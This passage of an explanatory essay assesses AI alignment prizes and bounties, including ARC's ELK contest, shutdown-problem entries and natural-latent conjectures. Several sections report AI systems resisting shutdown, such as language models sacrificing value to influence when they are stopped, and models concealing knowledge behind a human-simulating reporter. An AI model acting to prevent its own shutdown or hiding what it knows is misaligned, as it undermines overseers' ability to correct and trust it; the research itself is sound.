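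Some people learned a good deal without producing anything that ARC needed. A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had never done technical safety research set aside a week for the contest. The manager's proposal survived some of the listed counterexamples but failed against a very similar one. The manager learned the most in the first three days. The experience made the manager more optimistic about solving alignment, but the manager did not think the proposal had brought a solution noticeably closer.

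Judging took up researchers' time, which was scarce at ARC. By mid-January Xu had handled all the reviews, and ARC had received more entries than it expected. At an average of one hour per entry, reviewing would have taken one of its two researchers almost five working weeks. A larger contest would have needed more judges, who would have had to learn which objections ARC considered acceptable.

### What winners did next

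Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety work, paid for a research and networking event for the ELK prize winners. The table of grants lists the sum as $72,000, but the longer description lists $54,543. Bergal supported the grant because the contest had presumably selected people who were unusually likely to contribute to alignment, and because similar events had often drawn people further into the field.

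Some winners later received grants. Hoagy Cunningham, who had proposed training the reporter alongside another AI system, received $20,000 for six months of research on preventing hidden codes in such arrangements. The research followed directly from the counterexample to the simplest version of that idea. Simon Skade received $35,625 for three months of independent study of alignment, and Marks received $26,000 for a three-person review of research agendas. Derek Shiller, who had proposed training a sequence of reporters, received $11,000 for a project on digital consciousness, a subject only distantly related to ELK.

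Jacob Hilton won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. He later joined ARC and is the first author of its 2026 paper on cumulative squared error. ARC wanted this kind of outcome, but Hilton was already an experienced AI researcher at the time and might well have joined ARC without the contest.

These careers are encouraging, but they don't show how much difference the prizes made, because nobody followed a comparable group of people who read the report without entering or who narrowly missed a prize. The contest may have brought good researchers into alignment, or it may have identified people who were already entering the field. Even in the second case, it helped later funders, because a winning entry gave them something to assess before they paid for several months of work.

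The Long-Term Future Fund also supported work that ARC's worst-case rule would have discouraged. In March 2023 it approved $167,480 for four people to extend Discovering Latent Knowledge, a method that searches inside a language model for a signal that behaves as a measure of truth should. For example, if the signal gives a statement a 70% probability of being true, it should give the opposite statement 30%. The team planned to add conditions linking several statements.

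Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, expected this work to produce at most a solution for average cases. It might detect dishonesty in ordinary use but would fail if developers trained a model against the detector. Larsen still supported the grant because a warning could persuade developers to stop before they built something more dangerous. The team had no established research record, so he relied partly on strong references. The fund thus judged the applicants in advance, which ARC's contest had avoided, but this allowed it to support a method with a known weakness.

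### ELK since the contest

When ARC published the problem in December 2021, its researchers hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why ELK was hard. By the end of 2022 they had moved to a different approach. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how one might distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. The method is to explain why the model normally predicts that the diamond will be visible, then raise an alarm if it makes the same prediction for a different reason. If the usual explanation is that nobody moved the diamond, a prediction that depends on a screen in front of the camera should trigger the alarm.

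This approach does not appear among the families of winning proposals. It also requires a precise account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, which led the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to study how to make good estimates without a complete proof. ARC described its paper on the "presumption of independence" as addressing an open problem central to its work on ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians often reason this way informally, but they have no general rule for revising such an estimate when they discover a connection.

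EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, took a more experimental approach to ELK. It began studying the problem in language models, where researchers can run tests without first finding a method that works in every imaginable world. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common way to find out what a model has learned is still some version of asking it. A human simulator would pass many such tests, so a good experimental result would not solve ARC's original problem.

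In 2026 ARC is still working on the mathematics of estimation, so its own route to ELK is unfinished. It has also offered prizes again, through its estimation contest.

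## Whether essay and problem contests produce lasting research

ARC could answer an ELK proposal with a counterexample, but most other contests in alignment theory have asked for writing on a broad subject and left judges to pick the best pieces. The earliest was the AI Alignment Prize, which Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano ran from November 2017 with Christiano's money. They wanted pieces of any length that presented novel technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment and that entrants had published online during the round.

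### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Sum promised | Sum paid | Average paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 per participant |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

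The first round went so well that the organisers tripled the prize money. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won $5,000 for "Goodhart Taxonomy", a post that sorts the ways optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the real goal. Five others won $2,000 each, including John Maxwell. The judges did not like his overall proposal but found his philosophical ideas intriguing.

In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a long paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can become misaligned. In the third round, Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won $7,500 for an essay explaining her research agenda. The fourth round had two first prizes of $7,500. Alexander Turner won one for a method that penalises an AI system for changing its ability to achieve other goals, and Abram Demski and Garrabrant won the other for a series on agents that are part of the world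 they reason about.

Part of the fall in entries may come from the way the organisers counted them. For the third round they reported the number of participants rather than entries, and in the fourth they stopped people from submitting lists of several entries. But the drop concerned Mowshowitz and Slepnev enough that they gave people five and a half months for the last round. It still attracted only ten entries, and they then closed the prize.

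### Why people stopped entering

The last round paid more than five times as much per entry, on average, as the first. One reader of the final announcement thought that falling participation should correct itself, because fewer rivals would mean a better chance of winning. Slepnev disagreed. He wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Prestige was the stronger incentive, he argued, and it falls with the number of entries, so each small round would lead to a smaller one.

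Slepnev also thought that novelty had attracted many of the early entrants. He guessed that offering ten times as much money might bring the number of entries back up, but that most of the additional entries would be bad.

A participant gave a different explanation in the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement. About 30 people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment may have tried the contest early on, then given up because the winning entries looked better than anything they could produce. The participant had felt this way in the second round. Others said they stopped paying attention because most winners were established people who would have done the work anyway.

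The list of winners makes this discouragement understandable. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared eight of the 17 prizes, worth $38,000 of the $60,000. People without an affiliation won $4,000 in the first round and $1,000 in the second. An average payment of $2,000 is little incentive for newcomers who think their chances are far below average. One person who never entered expected a competitive entry to take about a month, which would cost Nadia $5,000. With a $5,000 prize, she would break even only if she were certain to win.

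The same list would result if very few people were able to do good work on alignment in 2018. Another commenter argued that this was the case and that the organisers had stopped too soon. In the commenter's view, rewarding established researchers would look wasteful at first, but others would work to improve once they trusted that the money would keep coming, which might take more than a year. The AI Alignment Prize lasted 14 months, so it ended at about the time this effect might have begun. The organisers paid at least what they had promised in every round, and more in three of them, but they did not keep their entrants.

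Slepnev said that the main constraint was time, not money, and that he had suggested closing the prize because a project without growth was no fun to run. After hearing how people had entered the field, he concluded that a competition was a poor way to support beginners, who needed gradual rewards, and that a subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. Others replied that experienced mentors were already scarce and that money was unlikely to produce more of them. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize. After several reminders, a reader who had looked for the write-up and not found it asked whether it had ever appeared.

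### The AI Alignment Awards and their judges

Four years later, the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards aimed their contest mainly at newcomers. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* puts finding promising researchers first among the contest's aims, ahead of raising awareness and making progress on the problems.

One of the contest's two questions was about **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained in mazes with a green exit may learn to look for green things. In a new maze, it could navigate skilfully past a red exit to a green plant. The other question was how to ensure that powerful AI systems remain open to being shut down.

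The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They awarded a total of about $66,000 to 12 of the 118 entries. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $75,000 for the contest, according to a figure it updated after the results.

The choice of judges drew criticism as soon as the contest opened. One commenter counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among the four judges. The commenter wrote that researchers outside the field would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior machine-learning researcher who took its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another AI contest, expected the large sums, subjective criteria and insular panel to look suspicious even if the judges were fair. His contest had a more precise scoring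 guide, a broader panel and outside reviewers.

The organisers answered that they had chosen panel members who understood the two problems. Lauro Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Nate Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers said they would have preferred a more diverse panel, all else equal.

Their argument that the problems were still too vague for precise grading is reasonable, but it makes the choice of judges more important, because judges must rely on their own views when the criteria don't determine which entry is best. The researcher who considered corrigibility mostly solved on the technical side associated two of the judges, Soares and John Wentworth, with the belief that alignment needs an entire scientific revolution. He wondered how they would treat a more modest proposal and offered to join the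 panel. The final judges were Soares, Wentworth and Richard Ngo.

The results suggest that the panel's tastes were broader than this critic feared. One of the $6,000 prizes went to a large experimental study by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. One finding was that a common training method made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three.

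Some prizes rewarded understanding more than results. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical account of how training can give an AI system a goal that merely tends to accompany the intended one. Wentworth did not find the proposal particularly promising, and noted that Ruthenis agreed, but he thought it showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. The award makes sense for a contest meant to find researchers, though a funder who wanted only a solution would have had less reason to pay for the proposal.

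### Two winning entries on shutdown

Maximilian Snyder, who also won $11,000, proved that two reasonable requirements for an AI system contradict each other. The first is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the system should prefer the one that achieves more on average. The second is that if one action achieves more than another whether or not shutdown happens, the system should prefer it. The second requirement is meant to stop the system from sacrificing anything to change the chance of shutdown.

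Four actions are enough to show the conflict. The numbers here are only an illustration.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The second requirement makes the system prefer A to B, because 1 is more than 0 and 11 is more than 10. It prefers C to D for the same reason. The first requirement makes it prefer B to C, because both carry a 10% chance of shutdown and B has the higher average. It likewise prefers D to A. The system therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so it has no best choice.

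Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing proposals, because anyone who claims to have solved the shutdown problem must now explain which requirement their system violates. Anyone can check the proof in a few minutes, but Soares had to estimate its value, which depends on whether future proposals run into the conflict between the requirements.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for an entry on designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Two theorems in the entry suggest that, under fairly weak conditions, more useful agents will want to interfere with the button more often. The entry also proposes a possible way around this difficulty.

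In a simplified version of the argument, an agent earns money and, to be useful, must prefer a long run that earns $2 to one that earns $1. If it is indifferent between the $1 run and an early shutdown, it must prefer the $2 run to the shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button. If it is instead indifferent between the $2 run and the early shutdown, it must prefer the shutdown to the $1 run, and it may try to get itself shut down.

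Thornley proposes giving up the assumption that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone may be unable to choose between a job in Oslo and one in Lisbon, and remain undecided after one employer adds $100 to the salary. If an agent lacks a preference in this way between runs of different lengths, extra earnings never give it a reason to prefer a longer run. To train such an agent, developers would put it in the same situation repeatedly and reward it for varying the length of its runs.

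Soares called the entry a great start but wanted it to be shorter and to explore further what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of rational choice.

### A contest to change the funder's mind

Open Philanthropy used its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest to seek arguments that could change its own views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. That was nearly four times what the AI Alignment Prize had paid over its four rounds.

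The winners mostly argued that the risk was lower or further away than Open Philanthropy believed. Some readers took the awards as a sign that the funder had become less worried. Schukraft replied in a comment on the announcement that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that other employees might have chosen different winners. Readers asked which arguments had changed anyone's mind, since this was the contest's purpose and only the judges could know.

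Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views had come from outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which people tried to persuade each other about existential risks. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

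### What became of the winning entries

Of the 2023 entries, Thornley's has the clearest record of follow-up research. *Philosophical Studies* published a paper on the theorems in 2024. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) then proved that, under certain further conditions, agents with the proposed preferences ignore the probability of each possible run length. Such agents behave much like a person who is sure they cannot affect when they will die.

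Researchers have also tested the idea in experiments. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around a grid, and the agents learned to pursue goals well while varying the length of their runs. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to language models, then tested them in unfamiliar situations where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. They found that training lowered the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in another. The share of prompts on which interfering was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none.

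These results are encouraging, but the remaining probabilities are high for a safety method. The value of the whole approach is also disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about catastrophes, though without challenging its proof. An agent that prefers to keep running may still prefer to stop when asked, just as a dog may drop food on command.

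Thorstad also argues that the proposed training would make AI systems much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long game. An agent trained to choose each length half the time would average 50.5 coins. It would still get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because they compare its result only with the best possible result in a game of the same length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

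The judges could not have known in 2023 how this argument would develop, and it is still unsettled three years later. But the entry has clearly been useful to other researchers. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a way to build shutdown tests for AI systems, cites three papers by Thornley.

Some winners of the earlier prize also kept producing research. Within about three months of the first round, another participant had worked with Garrabrant to turn "Goodhart Taxonomy" into a formal paper. Ryan Carey won $2,500 in the fourth round for a post on corrigibility and returned to the subject in *Human Control* (2023). In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest*, Carey explained that safety requires more than an AI system that obeys an instruction to shut down. The person in charge must also be able to notice danger in time to give it, and the system must avoid activities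 that would cause a disaster if it stopped halfway, such as juggling dynamite.

Turner and four colleagues published theorems in 2021 on why the best strategy for many goals involves seeking power. Researchers still debate this line of work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values does little to predict what it will do. The theorems are not the work that won the prize, so they are better evidence of whether the judges recognised a productive researcher than of the winning entry's value.

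### What the entrants would have done anyway

Like the ELK prize, these contests may have identified good researchers without bringing them into the field. CHAI (2019), a research centre at Berkeley, called Turner a former intern in the headline announcing his fourth-round prize. Turner had developed the idea behind his third-round entry for his internship application and extended it for a statistics course. He worked on it for five to ten hours a week alongside his studies and other research. The internship therefore explains his entry into the field at least as well as the prize does.

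Thornley is a similar case. The University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* page lists a doctorate finished in 2022, a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and a research post at Oxford from the same year. The fellowship was advance funding, and the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* (2023) includes a draft of the shutdown theorems in its news. Thornley later moved to MIT and still works mainly on the shutdown problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* profile. The prize was worth about three months of Nadia's time. Salaries must have paid for most of the later work, and outsiders cannot tell whether Thornley would have written the theorems without the contest.

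The best evidence that a contest caused work to be written comes from two winners' accounts. Garrabrant said that "Goodhart Taxonomy" had been about 20% written for months and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize, and that completing it led to later public writing. Kosoy usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems, but thought an essay would suit the contest. She said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all.

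In both cases the prize seems to have persuaded a professional researcher to write down ideas they already had. This is what one would expect from a prize of a few thousand dollars, and it can be worth the money because others cannot build on unpublished ideas. These cases are weaker evidence that such a prize can start a new line of research. The accounts also come from winners, who may have felt some pressure to credit the prize.

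After the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, a reader complained that Everitt and Hutter had already been working on their 67-page paper, so the prize could not have caused it. Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which good alignment work reliably received money. Rewarding such papers is fair to researchers, but it makes the quality of the winners weak evidence of what the money achieved.

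There is less evidence about newcomers. One person wrote after the first round that the prize had led them to put some effort into alignment, because it suggested that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. They took notice when someone they had once argued with online was among the winners. An entrant in the 2023 contest said it forced them to read more about how complex the problem is. Neither comment shows whether the person stayed in the field.

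The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards could still compare their 12 prizewinning entries with the 12 that came closest to winning, but the sample would be very small. If six winners and four near-misses were working on alignment three years later, a gap at least that large in the winners' favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparison would also miss any effect the contest had on both groups, such as persuading them to study the problem.

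To measure that effect, funders would need to compare contests with similar topics or periods without one. Brunt and colleagues could make this comparison because the prizes for English farm machinery rotated. An alignment funder could similarly offer prizes for work on shutdown one year and on goal misgeneralisation the next, then count the papers on each. With only a few dozen entries a year, it would probably take many rotations to detect an effect.

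## Whether agent-foundations questions can be stated exactly enough for a bounty

The judges of the essay contests had to rely on their own views because the problems were too vague to settle which entry was best. A sponsor who can write a problem as a mathematical conjecture relies less on a judge's opinion, since a proof is either valid or it isn't. John Wentworth, one of the judges of the AI Alignment Awards, tried this in 2025 with the researcher David Lorell. They offered $500 each for proofs of two conjectures in agent foundations.

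Both conjectures concern **natural latents**, which Wentworth and Lorell use to study when two minds that make the same predictions must also share concepts. A latent is something an observer infers instead of seeing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. A person and an AI system could make all the same forecasts but infer different things. Developers would then have trouble telling the system what people want, because people mostly care about things they infer, such as whether a friend is happy.

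### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone picks a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The first batch is a good guide to the second, since 900 heads in one suggests about 900 in the other. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information.

The coin's bias accounts for all of this. If an observer already knows that the bias is 90%, the first batch gives no further information about the second. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls this property **mediation**. An observer can also estimate the bias from either batch alone, usually to within about three percentage points, which the paper calls **redundancy**. A natural latent has both properties.

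Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches and Λ the latent. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after someone learns B. I(A; B | C) is the information that B gives about A to someone who already knows C. The conditions allow a small error ε, and redundancy comes in two versions:

mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

stochastic redundancy: I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

deterministic redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

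The stochastic version requires that one batch leave little more to learn about the latent from the other. The deterministic version is stricter, because one batch must determine the latent's value almost completely. The coin's bias roughly satisfies the stochastic version, since a second batch adds only about half a bit of information about it. It fails the deterministic version because no practical number of flips will reveal its hundredth decimal place.

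Rounding can produce a latent that does better on the deterministic version. In an extreme case, Wentworth and Lorell keep only the median flip, which shows whether a batch had more heads or more tails. Someone who has seen only the second batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. But the median leaves most of the connection between the batches unexplained. The table extends their calculation to finer rounding, with approximate figures in bits.

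| What the latent records about the first batch | Connection left unexplained | Uncertainty after seeing only the second batch | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| More heads or more tails | 2.9 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Number of heads, in four equal ranges | 2.0 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Number of heads, in eight equal ranges | 1.2 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

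The bias itself has stochastic errors that sum to about 1 bit. Dividing the bias into eight ranges therefore gives a deterministic latent that is only about 1.6 times worse, even though the deterministic standard is stricter.

### The first conjecture

The first bounty, from April 2025, was for a proof of Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture that whenever a latent meets the stochastic conditions with error ε, some latent meets the deterministic conditions with an error of roughly ε. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, but said that a much larger multiple might be a judgement call. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones, and to shrink to zero with ε. Without such limits the problem would be trivial, because a latent that records nothing meets the conditions if the permitted error is large enough.

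The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The possible outcomes then fall into separate blocks, and each value of X₁ or X₂ belongs to only one. Either variable therefore determines the block's label, and the label accounts for everything the two have in common. Real data rarely divide this way. Even in the coin example, any number of heads in one batch can occur with any number in the other, so there is only one block and its label carries no information.

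Wentworth and Lorell wanted the conjecture because of their main theorem, which concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural in the deterministic sense, any latent of Bob's that mediates between X₁ and X₂ must determine it. Bob's latent has to capture everything the two variables share, including Alice's latent, because she could work hers out from either variable. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so a guarantee that covers every possible Bob requires each variable to determine Alice's latent.

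Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic definition in an earlier version of the paper (March 2025). That version of the theorem needed an extra assumption about how the agents' latents were related, and its guarantee was harder to interpret. They call that version "mediocre" in the online edition of *Natural Latents*. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem under both definitions. The deterministic definition is cleaner but covers fewer latents, and a proof of the conjecture would show that switching to it loses little.

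### A failed proof and a weaker success

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. On 22 August 2025 they announced a proof with a bound of 9ε in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They closed the bounty and said they would accept the $500 as a bonus.

The proof began by replacing the original latent with a new one, drawn at random using only X₂. This made one redundancy condition hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell used an earlier lemma to show that the other errors would grow by only a small multiple.

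Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through the proof to gain experience and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. The lemma depended on an approximation that is accurate when two probabilities are nearly equal. Its proof scaled most of the probabilities down until the differences between them were tiny. But if one probability is twice another, it is still twice as large after both are divided by a million, so the approximation never becomes accurate. Harwood and Gillen found a case where the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found others where it could grow without limit.

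At Nadia's rate of $30 an hour, 20 hours of checking would cost $600, which is more than the bounty. If an outsider had submitted the same proof, Wentworth and Lorell might well have paid for it, since they believed it when they wrote it and had asked only for the level of rigour in their own posts. If a problem is stated exactly, people can eventually agree whether a proof is correct, but checking is cheap only if the proof is short or a computer can check it.

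The flaw did not refute the conjecture. In a numerical search over pairs of two-valued variables, Harwood and Gillen found that the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times worse than the best stochastic one. They also nearly proved the special case in which each variable is equally likely to take either value. A counterexample would be hard to establish because one would have to rule out every possible deterministic latent. One reader described a case where seven natural candidates all had errors above 5ε, but another latent had an error of about 2.5ε.

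In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof that the deterministic errors sum to at most 1,771 times the stochastic ones. Contributors later reduced the constant to 96, and one showed that it cannot be below about 1.95. Suppose the stochastic errors sum to 0.003 bits. A constant of 1,771 then guarantees a deterministic latent whose errors sum to at most 5.3 bits. This bound is useless for two-valued variables, because a latent that records nothing has an error of at most 1 bit. A constant of 96 lowers the bound to 0.29 bits, and a constant of 2 would lower it to 0.006 bits.

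Lorell's first proof therefore settled whether a constant exists but did not provide the bound the bounty had asked for. If an outsider had submitted it, Wentworth and Lorell would have had to decide what it was worth. One participant in the discussion of the proof expected that if the true constant is about 2, a proof with a constant of 500 would not reveal much about why the conjecture holds.

Grants paid for much of the work. Wentworth and Lorell thank the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in their paper, and Harwood received money from ARIA, a British government research agency. At Nadia's salary, four months of two researchers' time would cost $40,000, which is 80 times the $500 bounty. Under the ordinary entry condition, the bounty could attract only someone who already had most of a proof or who wanted to work on the problem anyway.

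### The largest shared piece of information

The second bounty concerned "redunds", variables that meet the redundancy conditions whether or not they mediate. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the example of batches of rolls of a biased die, where the die's bias is the largest piece of information that one can calculate separately from each batch. Some pairs of variables have no natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that even these have a largest piece of shared information, which they call a maximal redund.

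More precisely, let Γ be any redund of X₁ and X₂ with stochastic error at most ε. The conjecture is that a single variable Ω exists for which all of these quantities are at most small multiples of ε:

I(Ω; X₂ | X₁), I(Ω; X₁ | X₂), H(Ω | X₁, X₂), and I(Γ; X₁, X₂ | Ω) for every such Γ.

The first two make Ω a redund. The third means that X₁ and X₂ together nearly determine Ω, and the last means that Ω contains nearly all the information Γ gives about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell thought that a proof with good enough bounds would also settle the first conjecture, so the winner could have collected $1,000.

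The zero-error case is again straightforward. Suppose two cameras film a light that is either red or green, and each picture has its own random noise. Linking every pair of pictures that can occur together produces a red group and a green group, and the group's colour is the maximal redund. But if a camera gets the colour wrong even once in a billion pictures, the two groups join. The maximal redund then carries no information even though the cameras almost always agree, so the approximate conjecture is the one that matters.

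It is also much harder. A reader who had spent some time on it pointed out that it generalises Gács–Körner common information, an established measure of what two variables share, and that information theorists have long struggled to define shared information among several variables. The reader then proposed a counterexample in which X₁ is a list of 1,000 fair coin flips and X₂ is a copy in which each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong. Someone who sees only the copy has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about any one original entry, so each original entry is a redund with a small error. A maximal redund must contain nearly all of every entry, and therefore nearly the whole list. But someone who sees only the copy has about 81 bits of uncertainty about the whole list, a thousand times the error for one entry.

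The reader had not proved that a maximal redund couldn't avoid this error by recording slightly less about each coin. It probably can't, because it would still have to remove most of the uncertainty about every coin, which adds at least some fixed amount of error per coin. The coins are independent, so these amounts add up, and with enough coins the total exceeds any fixed multiple of ε.

If this is right, the conjecture is false as stated. Wentworth and Lorell had said they might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ended hope for any similar theorem. This one leaves some hope, since the reader suggested repairing the conjecture by letting the permitted error grow with the amount of information the variables share. Someone would have to judge whether the repaired conjecture still served its original purpose. In August 2026, after Lorell's new proof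 of the first conjecture, another reader was still asking whether there had been any progress on redunds.

### What the theorems would show about AI systems

Suppose a neural network learns to predict the coin as well as a statistician does. If a researcher finds a set of internal values that mediates between the two batches, the main theorem guarantees that those values almost completely determine the median, whatever the network's internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain. The researcher could know this before working out how the network represents anything.

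The guarantee requires the person and the network to make the same predictions about both observations. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but no disagreement between these predictions. The network must also contain a mediating latent, and someone has to find it. Even then, Wentworth and Lorell note, two agents must do the hard work of matching words to natural latents.

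A bigger question is whether the concepts people care about are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need structures built from several latents. Some important facts also can't be worked out from ordinary observations. In ARC's imaginary vault, a thief can take the diamond without changing the camera's picture. The footage then can't determine whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is not a natural latent of the footage.

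The bounty conjectures are a further step away from AI systems. The first shows that one definition can replace another with a bounded increase in error, but Lorell's proof gives no convenient way to find the deterministic latent. People can also accept the same mathematics and disagree about its importance. When Wentworth and Lorell announced their failed proof, they expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. One of the people who later worked on the 2026 bounds enjoyed the challenge but did not think the problem was particularly important to the wider research programme.

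### ARC's two matrix questions

ARC had offered larger bounties in May 2023, when *Prizes for matrix completion problems* announced $5,000 for an answer to either of two exact questions from ARC's work on estimating quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output.

Both concern a table of how strongly each pair of quantities varies together. Variance can't be negative, so the table must be **positive semidefinite**, meaning that it gives no weighted combination of the quantities a negative variance. If only some entries are known, this rule limits what the others can be. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation of A and C must be at least 0.62.

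Suppose the table has n rows and m known entries, including the diagonal. ARC first asked whether an algorithm could decide if any positive semidefinite table fits the known entries, in a number of steps roughly proportional to n × m. In the second question, the known entries come from multiplying a matrix A by its own transpose, so at least one positive semidefinite table must fit them. ARC wanted an algorithm that finds one in about the time it takes to calculate those entries. With 10,000 rows and 50,000 known entries, n × m is about 500 million steps, while ordinary matrix multiplication would take about a trillion.

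ARC would pay for a fast algorithm or for a proof, based on any hardness assumption in the published literature, that none exists. It set a three-month limit and offered smaller prizes for anything that helped it solve the problem or realise that it should give up. It expected a correct answer to be about as easy to verify as a paper at a leading theory conference, and warned that it might reject answers it could not understand.

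Nobody fully answered either question. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, three partial prizes of $500 went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis in a comment, and to Shalev Ben-David for connecting the task to another known problem.

Much of the difficulty came from the precision requirement. ARC allowed slightly negative variances, down to −ε, but the running time could grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If ε falls from 1/100 to 1/10,000, the logarithm doubles, while 1/ε becomes 100 times larger. Stavrianos won a share of the money for a comment on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*. He argued that the first question seems to require finding a matrix's smallest eigenvalue, and doubted that logarithmic growth was possible. ARC came to expect that only a weaker, polynomial dependence on 1/ε was achievable,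 and thought even this would be challenging. Less than three weeks after ARC announced the results, Angell (2024) presented solutions of that kind in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*. They came after the deadline and did not meet the original requirement.

By then ARC had weakened its goal. It had wanted an estimator that never implied a negative variance for any combination of quantities. It now required this only for a particular combination, and only when someone supplies a proof that its variance cannot be negative. ARC made this change partly because it had learned from the contest, for which it paid $1,500, that its questions probably had no easy answer. A related impossibility result by Eric Neyman also supported the change. Only ARC could tell how useful the contest had been, because solvers didn't need to know anything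 about its research programme to attempt the questions.

### A prize for a whole programme

Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the 2018 AI Alignment Prize for an essay on a research agenda that uses learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn from data, to define and analyse intelligent agents. In September 2022 Kosoy announced a $50,000 prize for other people's work on the agenda. ALTER, a nonprofit research organisation, would award it for the best substantial contribution submitted before 1 October 2023.

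The eligible topics included the mathematical properties of a formal definition of intelligence and models of how an AI system could learn people's values. ALTER said it might add topics during the year. It accepted papers and online posts from individuals or teams. An entrant could propose a new definition, which a bounty on a fixed theorem would not reward. The prize could cover ten months of Nadia's costs, and the winner might also be offered a research job.

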